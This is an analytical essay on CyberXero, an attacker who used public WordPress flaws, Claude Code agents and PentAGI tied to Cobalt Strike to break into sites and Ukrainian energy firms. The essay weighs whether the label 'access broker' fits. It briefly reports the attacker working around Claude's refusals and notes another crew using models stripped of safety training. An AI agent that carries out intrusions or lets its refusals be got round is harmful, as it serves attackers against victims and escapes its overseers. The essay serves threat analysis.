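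Hunt.io didn't link the operator to a state or a named group. It couldn't confirm that any of the attacks on councils had succeeded. It never recovered the application with the drone roles, so it couldn't tell what users with those roles saw. Hunt.io wrote that the data "does not tie" the camera tool to any military activity.

CloudSEK drew a bolder conclusion from a similar case. The broker it studied had captured hundreds of images from Ukrainian cameras and stolen source code from defence targets. Both CloudSEK and SOCRadar cite a July 2026 warning from the Dutch intelligence services that Russian state hackers were breaking into cameras in Ukraine and in EU and NATO countries. CloudSEK took the resemblance between the broker's activity and the hackers' as support for a link to the Russian state, with "moderate-to-high confidence", but left open which Russian service benefited.

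CloudSEK had more evidence, especially the stolen source code, but resemblance to a state operation is a poor basis for naming a sponsor when the method is this easy to copy. Anyone can download Ingram and use it against Ukraine, whether to spy for an army, to sell the pictures or because they personally support the war. SOCRadar, according to The Hacker News, kept closer to Hunt.io's standard. It described an attacker who chose Ukrainian energy companies by hand, but made no claim about government involvement.

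SOCRadar used much the same method in another investigation that October. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held the AI messages, stolen passwords and 46 builds of an encryptor.

As in the Aurora case, the encryptors make it much easier to establish what the owners do than what CyberXero does, although encryptors sometimes leak, as LockBit's builder did in 2022.

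## The two campaigns

CyberXero ran the mass campaign and the targeted campaign at the same time. In the mass campaign, the attacker started with a weakness and looked for websites in any country that had it, while the targeted campaign involved starting with Ukrainian organisations and looking for a weakness in each. SOCRadar gives July 2026 as the start date for the whole operation, so it's unclear which campaign came first.

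### The mass campaign

A WordPress site consists of the main program and plugins, which add features such as a shop, a contact form or a chat window. Outside companies and volunteers write most plugins, and site owners often forget to update them. An attack that works on one site usually works on others running the same version of the software, which is why criminals attack WordPress sites in bulk.

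The Hacker News names three flaws that CyberXero used. Two of them, CVE-2026-63030 and CVE-2026-60137, make up wp2shell. The third, CVE-2026-4815, is in Support Board, a plugin for chatting with customers. This SQL injection flaw lets an outsider insert their own commands into the queries a site sends to its database. The Hacker News gives these three as examples, so the attacker may have used others.

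All three were already public, so the attacker didn't have to discover anything, only to reach sites without the fix before other criminals did.

CyberXero wanted access and payment data, but the evidence for access is much better. The Hacker News reports how many administration panels and web shells the attacker obtained in one run, but gives no number of stolen cards and describes no code for copying them. Card theft is possible even at a shop that leaves payment to another company, because an intruder can alter the shop's checkout page. The published evidence doesn't show how much payment data the attacker got.

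### A run against 4,708 targets

The only detailed figures for the mass campaign come from a single automated run, which SOCRadar reconstructed from the open directory.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets scanned | 4,708 | – |
| Administration panels with confirmed access | 429 | 9.1% |
| Web shells placed within 61 seconds | 32 | 7.5% |

That is one web shell about every 1.9 seconds. The 61 seconds cover only the web shells, and The Hacker News doesn't report how long the scan took, so it would be wrong to say that CyberXero attacked 4,708 sites in a minute.

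Nobody could place web shells that fast by hand, so the attacker must have automated this step, but the speed doesn't show that AI was involved. Criminals were breaking into WordPress sites with ordinary scripts long before language models existed, and a script that already has access only needs to repeat the same upload. An AI agent that read each result before choosing its next command would probably need more than two seconds per site, though several agents could work in parallel. A script most likely placed the shells in those 61 seconds, though Claude may have written or started it.

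The attacker probably did get into most of the 429 panels, though it isn't entirely clear what "confirming access" to a panel means. Nearly every WordPress site has a login page that anyone can open, so if the targets were mostly WordPress sites and "confirming access" meant only finding that page, the share would be far above 9%.

The attacker had probably narrowed down the list of 4,708 targets beforehand, so the 9% success rate shouldn't be taken as the share of all WordPress sites that were open to attack. WordPress runs at least tens of millions of sites, and 9% of them would mean millions of open panels. The list is also tiny for an attack on the whole internet, which a good scanner can search for a particular service in about an hour. If CyberXero's scanner had picked out sites that seemed to run vulnerable software, more than nine in ten attempts on those sites still failed.

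The drop from 429 panels to 32 web shells is harder to explain. Some hosting companies stop the administration panel from changing files on the server, which would make a web shell difficult to plant. The attacker may also have chosen the sites that looked most useful, or tested the method on a few before going further. The final count may also be higher than 32, since that figure covers only the web shells planted during one 61-second period.

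None of these figures shows what the access was worth. A panel could belong to a busy shop or an abandoned blog, and abandoned sites are the least likely to be updated. Some of the 429 may have belonged to the same owner, and others may have been honeypots, decoy sites that researchers set up to watch attackers. Many criminals were using wp2shell, so some sites probably already had another intruder, and intruders on the same site tend to interfere with each other. The number that still worked a week later would be a better measure of the campaign's success than the number that worked on the day, but no one has published that figure.

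The figures from this run also can't be extrapolated to the whole campaign, because CyberXero had at least three months and could have made one run like this or hundreds, against the same list or new ones.

### The targeted campaign

SOCRadar describes the work against Ukrainian organisations as deep reconnaissance followed by manual exploitation. Reconnaissance involves cataloguing a company's machines and software, and can include finding out where staff log in from home and whether any of their passwords have leaked. Much of this can be done without touching the company's systems. Exploitation is the break-in, and "manual" suggests that the attacker worked out a separate way into each organisation instead of trying the same few flaws everywhere.

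How the attacker picked the organisations is less clear. They all supply energy or other utilities in Ukraine. Дунаев writes that the seven companies with signs of reconnaissance but no confirmed break-in included the national grid operator and the country's largest private energy group. SOCRadar didn't name them, but some Ukrainian outlets identified the two as Ukrenergo and DTEK. Ukraine has only one national grid operator, so the identification of Ukrenergo is hard to doubt. Neither company had confirmed it by 13 October.

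These are the two best-known Ukrainian energy companies. They are also among the best defended, after a decade of attacks by Russian state hackers. The attacker studied the biggest companies but got into a city's heating provider, and so seems to have started with the famous names and succeeded where the defences were weaker. However, the attacker may not have finished with the larger companies, as the operation was still running when SOCRadar published its report.

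The published accounts mention energy, utilities and critical infrastructure, but the only specific victim of data theft they describe in these industries is in heating. Three more Ukrainian organisations lost data, and neither The Hacker News nor Дунаев gives their industries. The accounts therefore don't establish that CyberXero stole data from four energy companies, although the headlines can give that impression.

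### The Kharkiv heating provider

Most apartment blocks in large Ukrainian cities have no boilers of their own. Central plants heat water and pipe it through the city, and residents pay the heating company each month. A single provider may therefore hold a resident's name and address for most homes in a city.

The attacker copied 564,073 subscriber records from the provider in Kharkiv. According to Дунаев, the records contain personal data, home addresses and billing account numbers. Пушкар rounds the count to 564,000 subscribers. SOCRadar presumably got the exact number by counting the rows in a file it had.

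The file's size is plausible too. Kharkiv had about 1.4 million residents before the full-scale invasion, or 560,000 homes at two and a half people per home. The file therefore probably covers nearly all of the provider's household customers, including many who have since left the city. It may also contain closed accounts and businesses.

This company accounts for about 90% of the 628,000 records in the headlines. The other three Ukrainian organisations lost roughly 64,000 between them.

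The attacker also took 213,340 entries from the provider's login records, with dates and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). The 628,000 can't include these entries, because they and the subscriber records add up to more than 777,000. Дунаев doesn't say whether the people logging in were customers or staff. If they were customers, the addresses could show roughly where each person was on a given day, and so who had moved abroad. If they were staff, the entries would be more useful for planning another break-in, because they show when and from where employees connect.

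Дунаев's list of what the attacker took does not include passwords or card numbers. The article still advises customers to change their passwords, which is sensible because an intruder who could copy the login records may also have been able to reach other tables.

For most customers the main danger is fraud. A caller who says the customer owes money for heating is much more convincing if they can read out the right address and account number than if they know only a phone number. Dunaev writes that databases like this most often end up being used for such calls. SOCRadar found no sign that anyone had sold or published the records.

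SOCRadar also warned that names combined with home addresses put specific people at risk, as well as their money. Kharkiv is less than 50 kilometres from the Russian border, and Russian forces have shelled and bombed it throughout the war. A list of who lives where could help someone find the home of an officer, an official or an engineer, whatever the thief wanted the data for.

By 13 October neither the companies nor Ukraine's cybersecurity authorities had commented publicly. The published accounts also omit the date of the theft and how the attacker got in. The second omission matters more, because it leaves open whether the attacker broke in through the provider's own website, using one of the WordPress flaws from the mass campaign.

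### Customer data and control systems

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs physical equipment, such as the pumps, valves and boilers of a heating network. Someone with access to it may be able to turn off the heat, which they couldn't do from the billing database because that contains only what the company needs to send out bills.

Everything CyberXero is known to have taken in Kharkiv is customer or office data. Neither The Hacker News nor Дунаев reports that the attacker reached a control system there or anywhere else. SOCRadar had the attacker's session logs and reconnaissance results, and it publishes research partly to attract customers. It would very likely have reported access to a Ukrainian heating network's controls, since that would have been the most alarming finding. So the attacker probably never had such access, or at least left no trace of it in the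 folder.

For comparison, an attack on another Ukrainian heating company in January 2024 did reach the controls. Risky Biz News' *New Russian ICS malware cuts heat to 600 Ukrainian apartment buildings* describes how Russian hackers cut off heating and hot water to part of Lviv, leaving more than 100,000 people without heating for almost two days. The industrial security company Dragos obtained a sample of the malware, which it named FrostyGoop. It was built for industrial equipment and could send commands directly to the devices that regulate the heating.

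Both campaigns targeted heating, but they had little else in common. The Lviv hackers needed software for a particular kind of controller and gained nothing they could sell, while CyberXero used public tools and did not interfere with the heating. The first steps of the two attacks may still have looked similar. Dragos believes, without firm evidence, that the Lviv hackers got in through flaws in the company's internet routers, and it estimates that they first did so about nine months before the heat went off. During those months, an outside observer would have seen an intruder in a heating company's network but no damage.

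### Which victims belong to which campaign

The Hacker News uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for each half of it. It lists the Kharkiv provider under the targeted campaign, but its earlier sentence about the four Ukrainian thefts directly follows its description of the WordPress flaws, which could suggest that all four belong to the mass campaign. The table assigns each group to its most likely campaign.

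| Victims | What happened | Campaign | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heating provider in Kharkiv | Theft of 564,073 subscriber records and 213,340 login entries | Targeted | The Hacker News lists it there |
| Three other Ukrainian organisations | Theft of about 64,000 records in total | Unknown | No industry or method reported |
| Seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies | Reconnaissance, no confirmed break-in | Targeted | They match its description |
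| Organisations in Poland, China and the Netherlands | Confirmed break-ins | Probably mass | The targeted campaign covered only Ukraine |
| Owners of the 429 administration panels | Confirmed access, with some web shells | Mass | The figures come from its automated run |

Assigning the Polish, Chinese and Dutch victims to a campaign is an inference. It assumes that SOCRadar's two campaigns cover everything the attacker did, but the attacker might well have noticed an interesting Polish company in the scan results and attacked it by hand.

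The three unassigned Ukrainian organisations could belong to either campaign. A scanner that searches the whole world will find some Ukrainian shops, and a shop with 20,000 customers would fit the average, as would a small utility. If all three were shops, the targeted campaign would have only one confirmed theft, although a very large one.

Дунаев adds that SOCRadar's report mentions more than 40 organisations worldwide. That is well above the 11 Ukrainian organisations in the table and far below 429. SOCRadar probably counted the organisations it could identify from the files, including those the attacker had only studied, so the number is probably not a count of victims.

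### What the attacker did and what the AI did

Claude Code, on the attacker's workstation, had the wider range of work. Its 51 agents had instructions for nearly every stage of a break-in, including scanning, reconnaissance, exploit chaining and post-exploitation. Exploit chaining means combining several weaknesses so that each one opens the way to the next. Post-exploitation is whatever an intruder does once inside, such as looking for passwords or moving to other machines.

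On the separate team server, the attacker had connected PentAGI to Cobalt Strike so that the agent could carry out attacks and generate payloads, the programs an attacker wants to run on a victim's machine. Through this connection, the agent can send the commands a person would normally type and can read the responses.

PentAGI runs on its owner's server, but here it used an outside provider's language model. The Hacker News doesn't name the provider, so Claude may have powered only one of the two setups. The article also doesn't describe any victim that the attacker reached through PentAGI. A competent person could connect the two programs in an evening, and the published evidence doesn't show whether the connection was useful to the attacker.

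SOCRadar calls the targeted campaign "manual", which seems to conflict with all this unless "manual" means that a person chose each target and directed the attack. That person could still have told an agent to list a company's servers and then decided what to try next. Дунаев writes that CyberXero used the Claude agents to find targets and do reconnaissance. Reconnaissance was a large part of the targeted campaign, so the agents probably helped with both campaigns. But no published account connects them to any particular theft, including the one in Kharkiv.

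The attacker also tried to get around Claude's refusals.

It is not known how much of the work the AI did. For comparison, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of that group's tactical operations (the individual steps of the attacks) on its own. The group had several instances of Claude Code working together, much as CyberXero had its agents. Anthropic contrasts the group with an intruder it had reported on earlier that year, who also used Claude but stayed closely involved in directing the work.

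The 80–90% figure may not apply to CyberXero, even though the tool is the same and the setup looks similar, because the setup is weak evidence of how closely a person supervises the agents. The same 51 agents could run overnight unattended or stop for approval before every command. SOCRadar could find out from the session logs by counting how many commands followed each instruction the user typed, and Anthropic could do the same for the accounts involved.

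Even a reliable percentage would need careful interpretation. Choosing a Kharkiv heating provider as a target is one decision, while scanning its servers may take thousands of commands. A count of operations would consist almost entirely of scanning, although the choice of target did more to determine who got hurt.

### Why leading ransomware affiliates mostly avoid these tools

On 22 November 2026 the blogger BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware attacks daily, asked why the most successful ransomware affiliates don't seem to use AI agents for break-ins. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) finds that newer and smaller crews are trying tools like PentAGI, while affiliates of leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida are mostly absent from the reports.

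Among the newer crews, WhiteArmor ran an attack tool called ARTEX from a server that anyone could trace to the group's public website. Another crew, n0n, used AI coding agents with models whose safety training had been removed. SOCRadar found that n0n had spent more than $7,000 on model use.

BushidoToken attributes the difference mostly to the work leading affiliates do. They attack large companies whose security staff watch the network day and night, so if an agent makes a mistake that staff notice, it can cost them a ransom of millions. The new tools are best at reconnaissance, attacking web applications and getting in, steps that leading affiliates usually skip by buying access from brokers. The affiliates then work fast inside Windows networks and on the servers that host a company's virtual machines, where BushidoToken thinks the tools still add little.

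Using a commercial AI provider also risks exposure, because the provider can log what its users do, close their accounts and help the police. An affiliate could avoid this by running a model on their own hardware, but powerful chips are expensive, and export controls make them hard to get in Russia.

CyberXero fits this account rather well. The mass campaign attacked web applications, the sort of work the tools do best. Most small websites have nobody watching them, and an attacker whose agent makes a mistake on one site loses only that site. CyberXero also took the risk that leading affiliates supposedly avoid, by leaving a record of the operation with at least one American AI company. And if affiliates leave the break-in to brokers, one would expect brokers to automate it. But the same is true of anyone who attacks websites in bulk, including card thieves, so this doesn't help much in deciding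 whether CyberXero is a broker.

BushidoToken's post partly acknowledges a weakness in its evidence. Researchers mostly see the AI use of careless attackers, and leading affiliates are probably more careful than beginners, so some of the difference between the two groups may reflect who gets caught. BushidoToken suspects that leading affiliates use models on their own machines to write scripts and phishing messages or to search stolen documents, and points out that this would be almost invisible.

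The known exceptions also weaken some of the proposed reasons. BushidoToken lists two, both discovered by SOCRadar. In the first, an affiliate of the INC and Lynx groups used a tool called CyberStrikeAI to break in through the security devices at the edge of companies' networks. The affiliate then reportedly used it against the Windows networks and virtual machine servers inside, where such tools are supposed to be of little use. The second is the affiliate of INC and The Gentlemen whose AI messages Ahmed reported on. That affiliate's system could handle everything from reconnaissance to extortion, including setting and negotiating the ransom. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), which probably describes the same operation, estimates that it targeted 62 organisations. In that operation, a person still had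 to approve what the AI proposed.

The two affiliates spent about $4,500 and $23,900 on model use. These are small sums next to a single seven-figure ransom, though BushidoToken treats the cost of running agents as one of the things that deter leading affiliates. Such costs would matter more to someone who sells access for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars at a time. CyberXero's spending on AI isn't public.

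## Whether both campaigns fit one access broker

An access broker would have a good reason to run both campaigns, since it could sell website logins cheaply in bulk and access to a utility individually at a high price. But several other explanations fit the findings about as well, and each would lead us to expect something different to happen to the victims next.

### SOCRadar's case

The Hacker News relays SOCRadar's conclusion and many of its findings, but not the reasoning that connects them. The likeliest reconstruction has three premises:

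1. CyberXero gains access in bulk.
2. CyberXero has the means to turn access into money.
3. CyberXero picks some targets because access to them is worth more.

Conclusion: CyberXero is a broker with both cheap and expensive stock.

The first premise is the best supported, because a single run opened 429 administration panels. The second depends on a machine that SOCRadar calls "monetization infrastructure". SOCRadar presumably had a reason for the name, but the coverage doesn't describe what ran on the machine. The third premise combines the finding that someone chose the Ukrainian targets by hand with an interpretation of why. The reason could have been the resale price, the customer database, a client's order or a dislike of Ukraine.

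Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A card thief who hacks shops, collects the money through a server and occasionally targets a big customer database would satisfy all three without ever selling a login. The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that CyberXero makes money by selling access to other people, which has the least evidence of the four.

### Signs of selling

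| Sign | Published evidence for CyberXero |
| --- | --- |
| A server for making money | One of the eight machines, purpose not described |
| An advertisement or a draft of one | None |
| A conversation with a buyer | None |
| A price attached to a login | None |
| A payment | None |
| A later attack on the same victim by someone else | None |

SOCRadar may have evidence that the coverage left out. If the attacker asked an AI agent to translate an advertisement, for example, the session logs would nearly settle the question. But SOCRadar monitors criminal forums and Telegram channels, so it is better placed than most companies to find an advertisement. If it had found one, it would probably have said so, and reporters would probably have repeated it.

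The evidence of a financial motive is better. The Hacker News writes that the attacker sought payment data as well as access in the mass campaign, and payment data from online shops is of little use except for fraud. The monetization machine also suggests a financial motive. SOCRadar applies "financially motivated" to both campaigns, but neither finding is much evidence of the motive for the targeted one.

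Later attacks on the same victims will become a better test as time passes. In one of CloudSEK's cases, the broker gained lasting control of an Italian marine safety company's network in January 2026, and a ransomware group claimed the company as a victim the next month. If CyberXero sells access to companies at that pace, some of the summer's victims should appear on ransomware sites by December. This test won't work for website logins, because buyers who use them to send spam, for example, don't announce it.

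### What the stock might be worth

Nobody has published a price for anything CyberXero took, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It uses ZeroFox's prices for network access to work out how much each of the 429 website logins would have to sell for to match the price of access to one utility.

| One entry into a utility | Price (US dollars) | Matching price per website login |
| --- | --- | --- |
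| Login of an ordinary domain user | 500–5,000 | 1.17–11.66 |
| Domain administrator | 8,200 | 19.11 |
| Premium listing in a critical sector | 50,000–100,000 | 116.55–233.10 |

ZeroFox's price list doesn't cover website logins, but if they all sold for $10 each, the run would earn $4,290. That is about the price of a good ordinary login to a utility's network, half the price of a domain administrator's login, and less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest premium listing. If half the logins stopped working before they sold, the run would earn a little over $2,100.

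Given these numbers, a broker would want to sell both kinds of access. The broker can repeat the mass campaign with little extra work, and ten equally successful runs would earn $42,900. A premium sale is worth more than that, but it might take weeks of manual work and might never happen.

However, it is doubtful that access to these targets would sell for the top price. ZeroFox doesn't include Ukraine among the regions where access sells at a premium. What a ransomware affiliate will pay depends on the ransom it expects, and a heating company in a city under bombardment is unlikely to have much to spare. The company would also face an outcry if it paid Russian-speaking criminals. A commercial buyer would therefore probably pay well below the premium price for access to the Kharkiv provider. A buyer who wanted to spy on Ukraine or damage its energy supply might pay more, so the third premise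 fits a state customer at least as well as a criminal one.

### Four other readings

Each of four alternatives to the broker label makes predictions that the published findings can partly check.

| Reading | What one would expect | What the coverage reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thief of data and cards | Large databases, card numbers, sales of data | Large databases, an interest in payment data, no card count or sale |
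| Ransomware affiliate in preparation | Network intrusions, stolen files, an encryptor, ransom notes | Stolen files and Cobalt Strike, no encryptor or note |
| Supplier to a Russian state buyer | Strategic targets, quiet handovers, a client's orders | Strategic targets, no handover or orders |
| Two operators sharing tools | Two sets of accounts and habits | Two campaigns and two AI setups in one operation |

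### A thief of data and cards

The best-documented part of the case, the 564,073 subscriber records from Kharkiv, fits a data thief better than an access broker. A broker doesn't need to copy a whole customer database, and copying it makes discovery more likely. A data thief would choose a heating provider for this file, which covers most homes in the city, even though a ransom was unlikely.

Bulk scanning also fits access brokering. An intruder whom Anthropic described in August 2025 picked victims opportunistically, partly through automated scans for devices exposed to the internet, and used Claude Code, an AI agent, to help with reconnaissance and break-ins. The intruder stole data on a large scale across several sectors, but extorted the victims directly instead of selling access to them.

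The interest in Ukraine's national grid operator is harder to explain. A grid operator moves electricity from power stations to local distributors and has no records of household customers. It has plenty of other data, but little that a phone scammer could use. The attacker may have worked through a list of well-known energy companies without checking what data each held, but that explanation is a bit convenient.

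The CyberXero coverage gives exact figures for heating customers, login entries and web shells, but none for cards. SOCRadar evidently counts cards when it has a file of them. Its *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another exposed server, whose owner used AI agents to break into three payment processors and steal 737,793 cards and more than four million other records. Sicuranext's *Operation Fashion Weak* (2026) also gives a total, almost 10,000 cards, for a server that ran more than a thousand fake shops.

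The attacker may have stolen few cards. Or the cards may never have passed through the workstation, because code on a hacked checkout page usually sends what it copies straight to a collection server. The monetization machine could be that server. If so, the main evidence that CyberXero is a broker would be evidence of card theft instead.

This reading is about as plausible as SOCRadar's. Both could be true, because someone who has copied a company's database can still sell access to its systems.

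### A ransomware affiliate in preparation

Ransomware affiliates often use Cobalt Strike, and most now copy a victim's files before encrypting them, so they can also threaten to publish them. CyberXero had Cobalt Strike and had copied files from four Ukrainian organisations. When SOCRadar published its report, the attacker's known activity went back only about three months. An affiliate could also receive the encryptor shortly before the attack, so it might not be in the affiliate's folder earlier on.

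The hacked websites could also fit this plan. *Server Mistake Exposes StopAndProtect's Hacked WordPress Network* (Waqas, 2026) describes an operation that had broken into almost 2,000 WordPress sites and used them to distribute malware, including ransomware, and to copy victims' files. An operation like that would use 429 administration panels for its next attack rather than sell them.

But encryptors turned up on the exposed servers of known affiliates of Aurora, INC and The Gentlemen. An attacker careless enough to expose live session logs, tokens and victims' data would probably have exposed an encryptor too, if they had one.

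The choice of victims also counts against this reading. Affiliates want companies that can pay, but the attacker spent a lot of effort on companies in a country at war. The coverage mentions no ransom demand to the Kharkiv provider, although the attacker could already have used what was stolen to extort it. A private demand is possible, since the company hadn't commented publicly by 13 October. Still, an affiliate preparing an attack seems the least likely of the three criminal explanations.

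### One server, two labels

Two companies have disagreed about a case much like CyberXero's. SOCRadar's *Operation Talked* (2026) describes a two-track campaign by an attacker who left 8,436 files open on a server in Moscow. The attacker scanned or attacked more than 1.1 million machines worldwide in one track, and in the other broke into nine Ukrainian defence, aerospace and aviation organisations, mostly to steal source code. SOCRadar called this Russia-linked espionage.

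CloudSEK and SOCRadar describe the same Russian-speaking broker. Both reports list the same main server, the same secondary machine and the same digital fingerprint of a Sliver program. Because the reports analyze the same server, they shouldn't count as two examples of brokers or spies who run two campaigns in parallel.

SOCRadar put its confidence in a "Russia-nexus" at 85% and gave six indicators:

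- commands typed by mistake in a Russian keyboard layout
- tools written in Russian
- an account with Netlas, a Russian search engine for internet-connected machines, which requires a Russian phone number and bank card
- a server from the Moscow cloud of Yandex, a Russian internet company, with the same requirements
- hands-on work inside a Ukrainian railway logistics operator
- a set of tools that fits the profile

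The first four indicators are good evidence that the attacker speaks Russian and has connections in Russia. They don't show whether the attacker is a spy or a criminal, because Russian criminals also have Russian keyboards and bank cards. SOCRadar calls the six indicators independent, but a single set of Russian identity documents, the attacker's own or borrowed, would be enough to get both the Netlas account and the Moscow server. The tools are mostly public, so the case for espionage depends mainly on the targets.

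SOCRadar also says the methods overlap with those of UAC-0056 and UAC-0114, which are labels Ukraine's CERT-UA uses for two separate groups. American agencies treat UAC-0056 as another name for Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence, and UAC-0114 is better known as Winter Vivern. The resemblance to both groups suggests that the methods are fairly common.

SOCRadar writes that the attacker's interactive work at the railway operator, including copying databases, was "consistent with espionage rather than financial crime". Yet CyberXero also copied databases from Ukrainian infrastructure, and SOCRadar called CyberXero financially motivated. Copying a Ukrainian company's database therefore doesn't show whether an attacker is a spy or a criminal. Both judgements can still be right, because a drone maker's source code is much harder to sell to ordinary criminals than a list of heating customers.

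CloudSEK based its label on different evidence. It noted that the attacker stopped once the access was good enough to sell, with no encryption, extortion or leak site. It then compared the victims with public ransomware claims. RansomHouse, an extortion group, claimed as a victim an American orthopaedic practice whose network the attacker had controlled. Tengu, another group, claimed the Italian marine safety company. CloudSEK reports several more cases, without naming the victims, in which the claim came weeks after the attacker's access.

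The variety of ransomware groups supports CloudSEK's argument because it suggests a seller with several customers. It isn't conclusive, since SOCRadar has found affiliates who each worked with two groups. Some victims may also have had two unrelated intruders, because the attacker mostly used public attack code that anyone could have tried on the same machines. But with several cases and no encryptor in the directory, "broker" is a reasonable label for the commercial half of the operation.

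CloudSEK thinks a criminal contractor who sells to state buyers best explains the Ukrainian half. It admits that the directory can't show whether a service gave direct orders, hired the attacker for the job or bought the results afterwards.

The two companies agree on most of the facts but differ over which half of the operation defines the attacker. SOCRadar treated the Ukrainian targets as the main focus of Operation Talked, but described CyberXero mainly by its commercial side. The difference is defensible, mainly because Operation Talked's attacker went after drone and aircraft makers. Still, someone who knew only the labels "espionage" and "access broker" would think the cases less alike than they are.

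CyberXero might be the operator of the Moscow server, working from new machines. Both operations used one of the wp2shell flaws, and CyberXero's first known activity was in July 2026, the month SOCRadar was monitoring that server. But one operation used Sliver and Kimi, a Chinese AI model, while the other used Cobalt Strike and Claude. SOCRadar had both sets of files and gave the operations separate names, so it probably found no account, key or server in common.

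### A supplier to a Russian state buyer

On this reading, CyberXero earns money from websites and also gives a Russian service access to Ukrainian energy companies. This explains the choice of targets better than any other reading. The grid operator, the largest private energy group and a heating provider near the front all matter to the Russian military, but few of them would attract a ransomware affiliate. Paganini writes that the stolen records include sensitive data from energy infrastructure. The coverage describes only the Kharkiv provider's customer and login records in any detail, although home addresses in Kharkiv can be useful to an army.

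A known case shows how a group can supply access for a destructive attack. The Hacker News' *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (2026) reports on an investigation by the Slovak security company ESET. On 16 July 2025, UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, got into a Ukrainian logistics company with a targeted phishing email. Its attachment led to a small program called MATCHBOIL, which downloaded a backdoor called MATCHWOK. A day later the group installed a second backdoor, MythicRatatoskr, which received its commands through Yggdrasil, an experimental peer-to-peer network. The second backdoor let the group run commands, copy files and take screenshots, and the group also used it to set up a relay into the company's network.

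UAC-0099 then handed the access to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit known for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. On 17 September, 63 days after the phishing email, Sandworm used the company's central Windows management to send its machines a deletion tool that wiped them. ESET saw UAC-0099 pass "validated targets" to Sandworm in several attacks, including this one. The victims were Ukrainian government, energy, logistics and grain organisations.

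The absence of damage at CyberXero's victims doesn't rule out a customer like Sandworm, because months can pass between a break-in and the damage, as they probably did in the attack on Lviv's heating.

The cases differ in other ways. UAC-0099 used phishing and its own malware, while CyberXero relied on public tools. ESET describes a collaboration between two groups aligned with the same government, and there is no sign that Sandworm paid for the access. An intelligence service that gets access from a group like UAC-0099 has less need to buy it from a criminal who leaves a working folder open and runs attacks through an American AI company.

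Some need may remain, and criminals and Russian spies do overlap. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026) describes RomCom, a group that both commits financial crime and collects intelligence. In one case, RomCom's malware reached an American engineering company through SocGholish, a system that shows fake software updates to visitors of hacked websites. SocGholish's operators explored the victim's system and then delivered the malware. A stock of hacked WordPress sites could therefore be useful to a group that spies, as well as to spammers and card thieves.

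The mass campaign doesn't rule out state hackers themselves either. *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists WPScan, a free scanner for WordPress sites, among the tools of Unit 29155. The quality of the work is also weak evidence of whether state hackers did it. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that AI has removed the skill advantage that used to set state hackers apart.

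Anthropic's September 2026 report offers a clearer example of espionage. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes a group that attacked more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to redirect travellers. CyberXero used the same AI tool and shared the interest in Ukraine, but also targeted payment data from online shops, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service.

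The coverage mentions no orders, regular pay or handover that would point to a state buyer. The evidence for one is mostly the choice of targets, and a Russian-speaking criminal who supports the war could have picked the same ones. CloudSEK had hundreds of camera images and stolen defence source code when it proposed a state customer. For CyberXero, a state buyer is a possibility worth checking, but not the best explanation.

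### Two operators sharing tools

The campaigns are different enough that two people could be behind them. One is automated and targets victims worldwide regardless of who they are, while the other involves studying a few companies for weeks. There are also two AI setups on two machines. Perhaps one person ran the website business with Claude Code while a colleague used PentAGI and Cobalt Strike against chosen targets, and both kept files in the same place. In that case, "broker" might accurately describe only one of them.

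Researchers sometimes mistake several attackers for one. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes attacks on Russian organisations in which two or three pro-Ukrainian groups were inside the same victim at once, which made it hard to tell which group used which methods. Rival criminal groups repeatedly hacked each other for control of the card-theft server that Sicuranext studied, so different people used it at different times.

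These examples matter less for CyberXero because SOCRadar's evidence came from the attacker's own working folder. Several groups can easily end up in the same victim's network, but strangers wouldn't share a working folder. Two close colleagues might, but then they would be one operation with a division of labour. The AI setups don't divide neatly between the campaigns either, since the Claude agents probably helped with both.

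One person could manage the workload, because once a scanner is running, its owner can spend the day on a single company. The attacker behind the Moscow server did both kinds of work for 14 months, and CloudSEK says "the same hands" were behind both. CyberXero had more automation and, as far as anyone has established, far fewer targets.

The session logs could probably show how many people were involved. Two users would tend to phrase instructions differently, make different typing mistakes and sometimes work on different tasks at the same time. SOCRadar had those logs and described a single operation with two "pipelines".

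Both campaigns therefore fit one attacker or one small team reasonably well. They also fit one access broker, but little in them favours a broker over a data thief who kept the access and might sell it later. The websites would be useful to either, and the largest confirmed theft, the Kharkiv database, is more typical of a data thief. A single confirmed sale of access would make SOCRadar's label the better fit.
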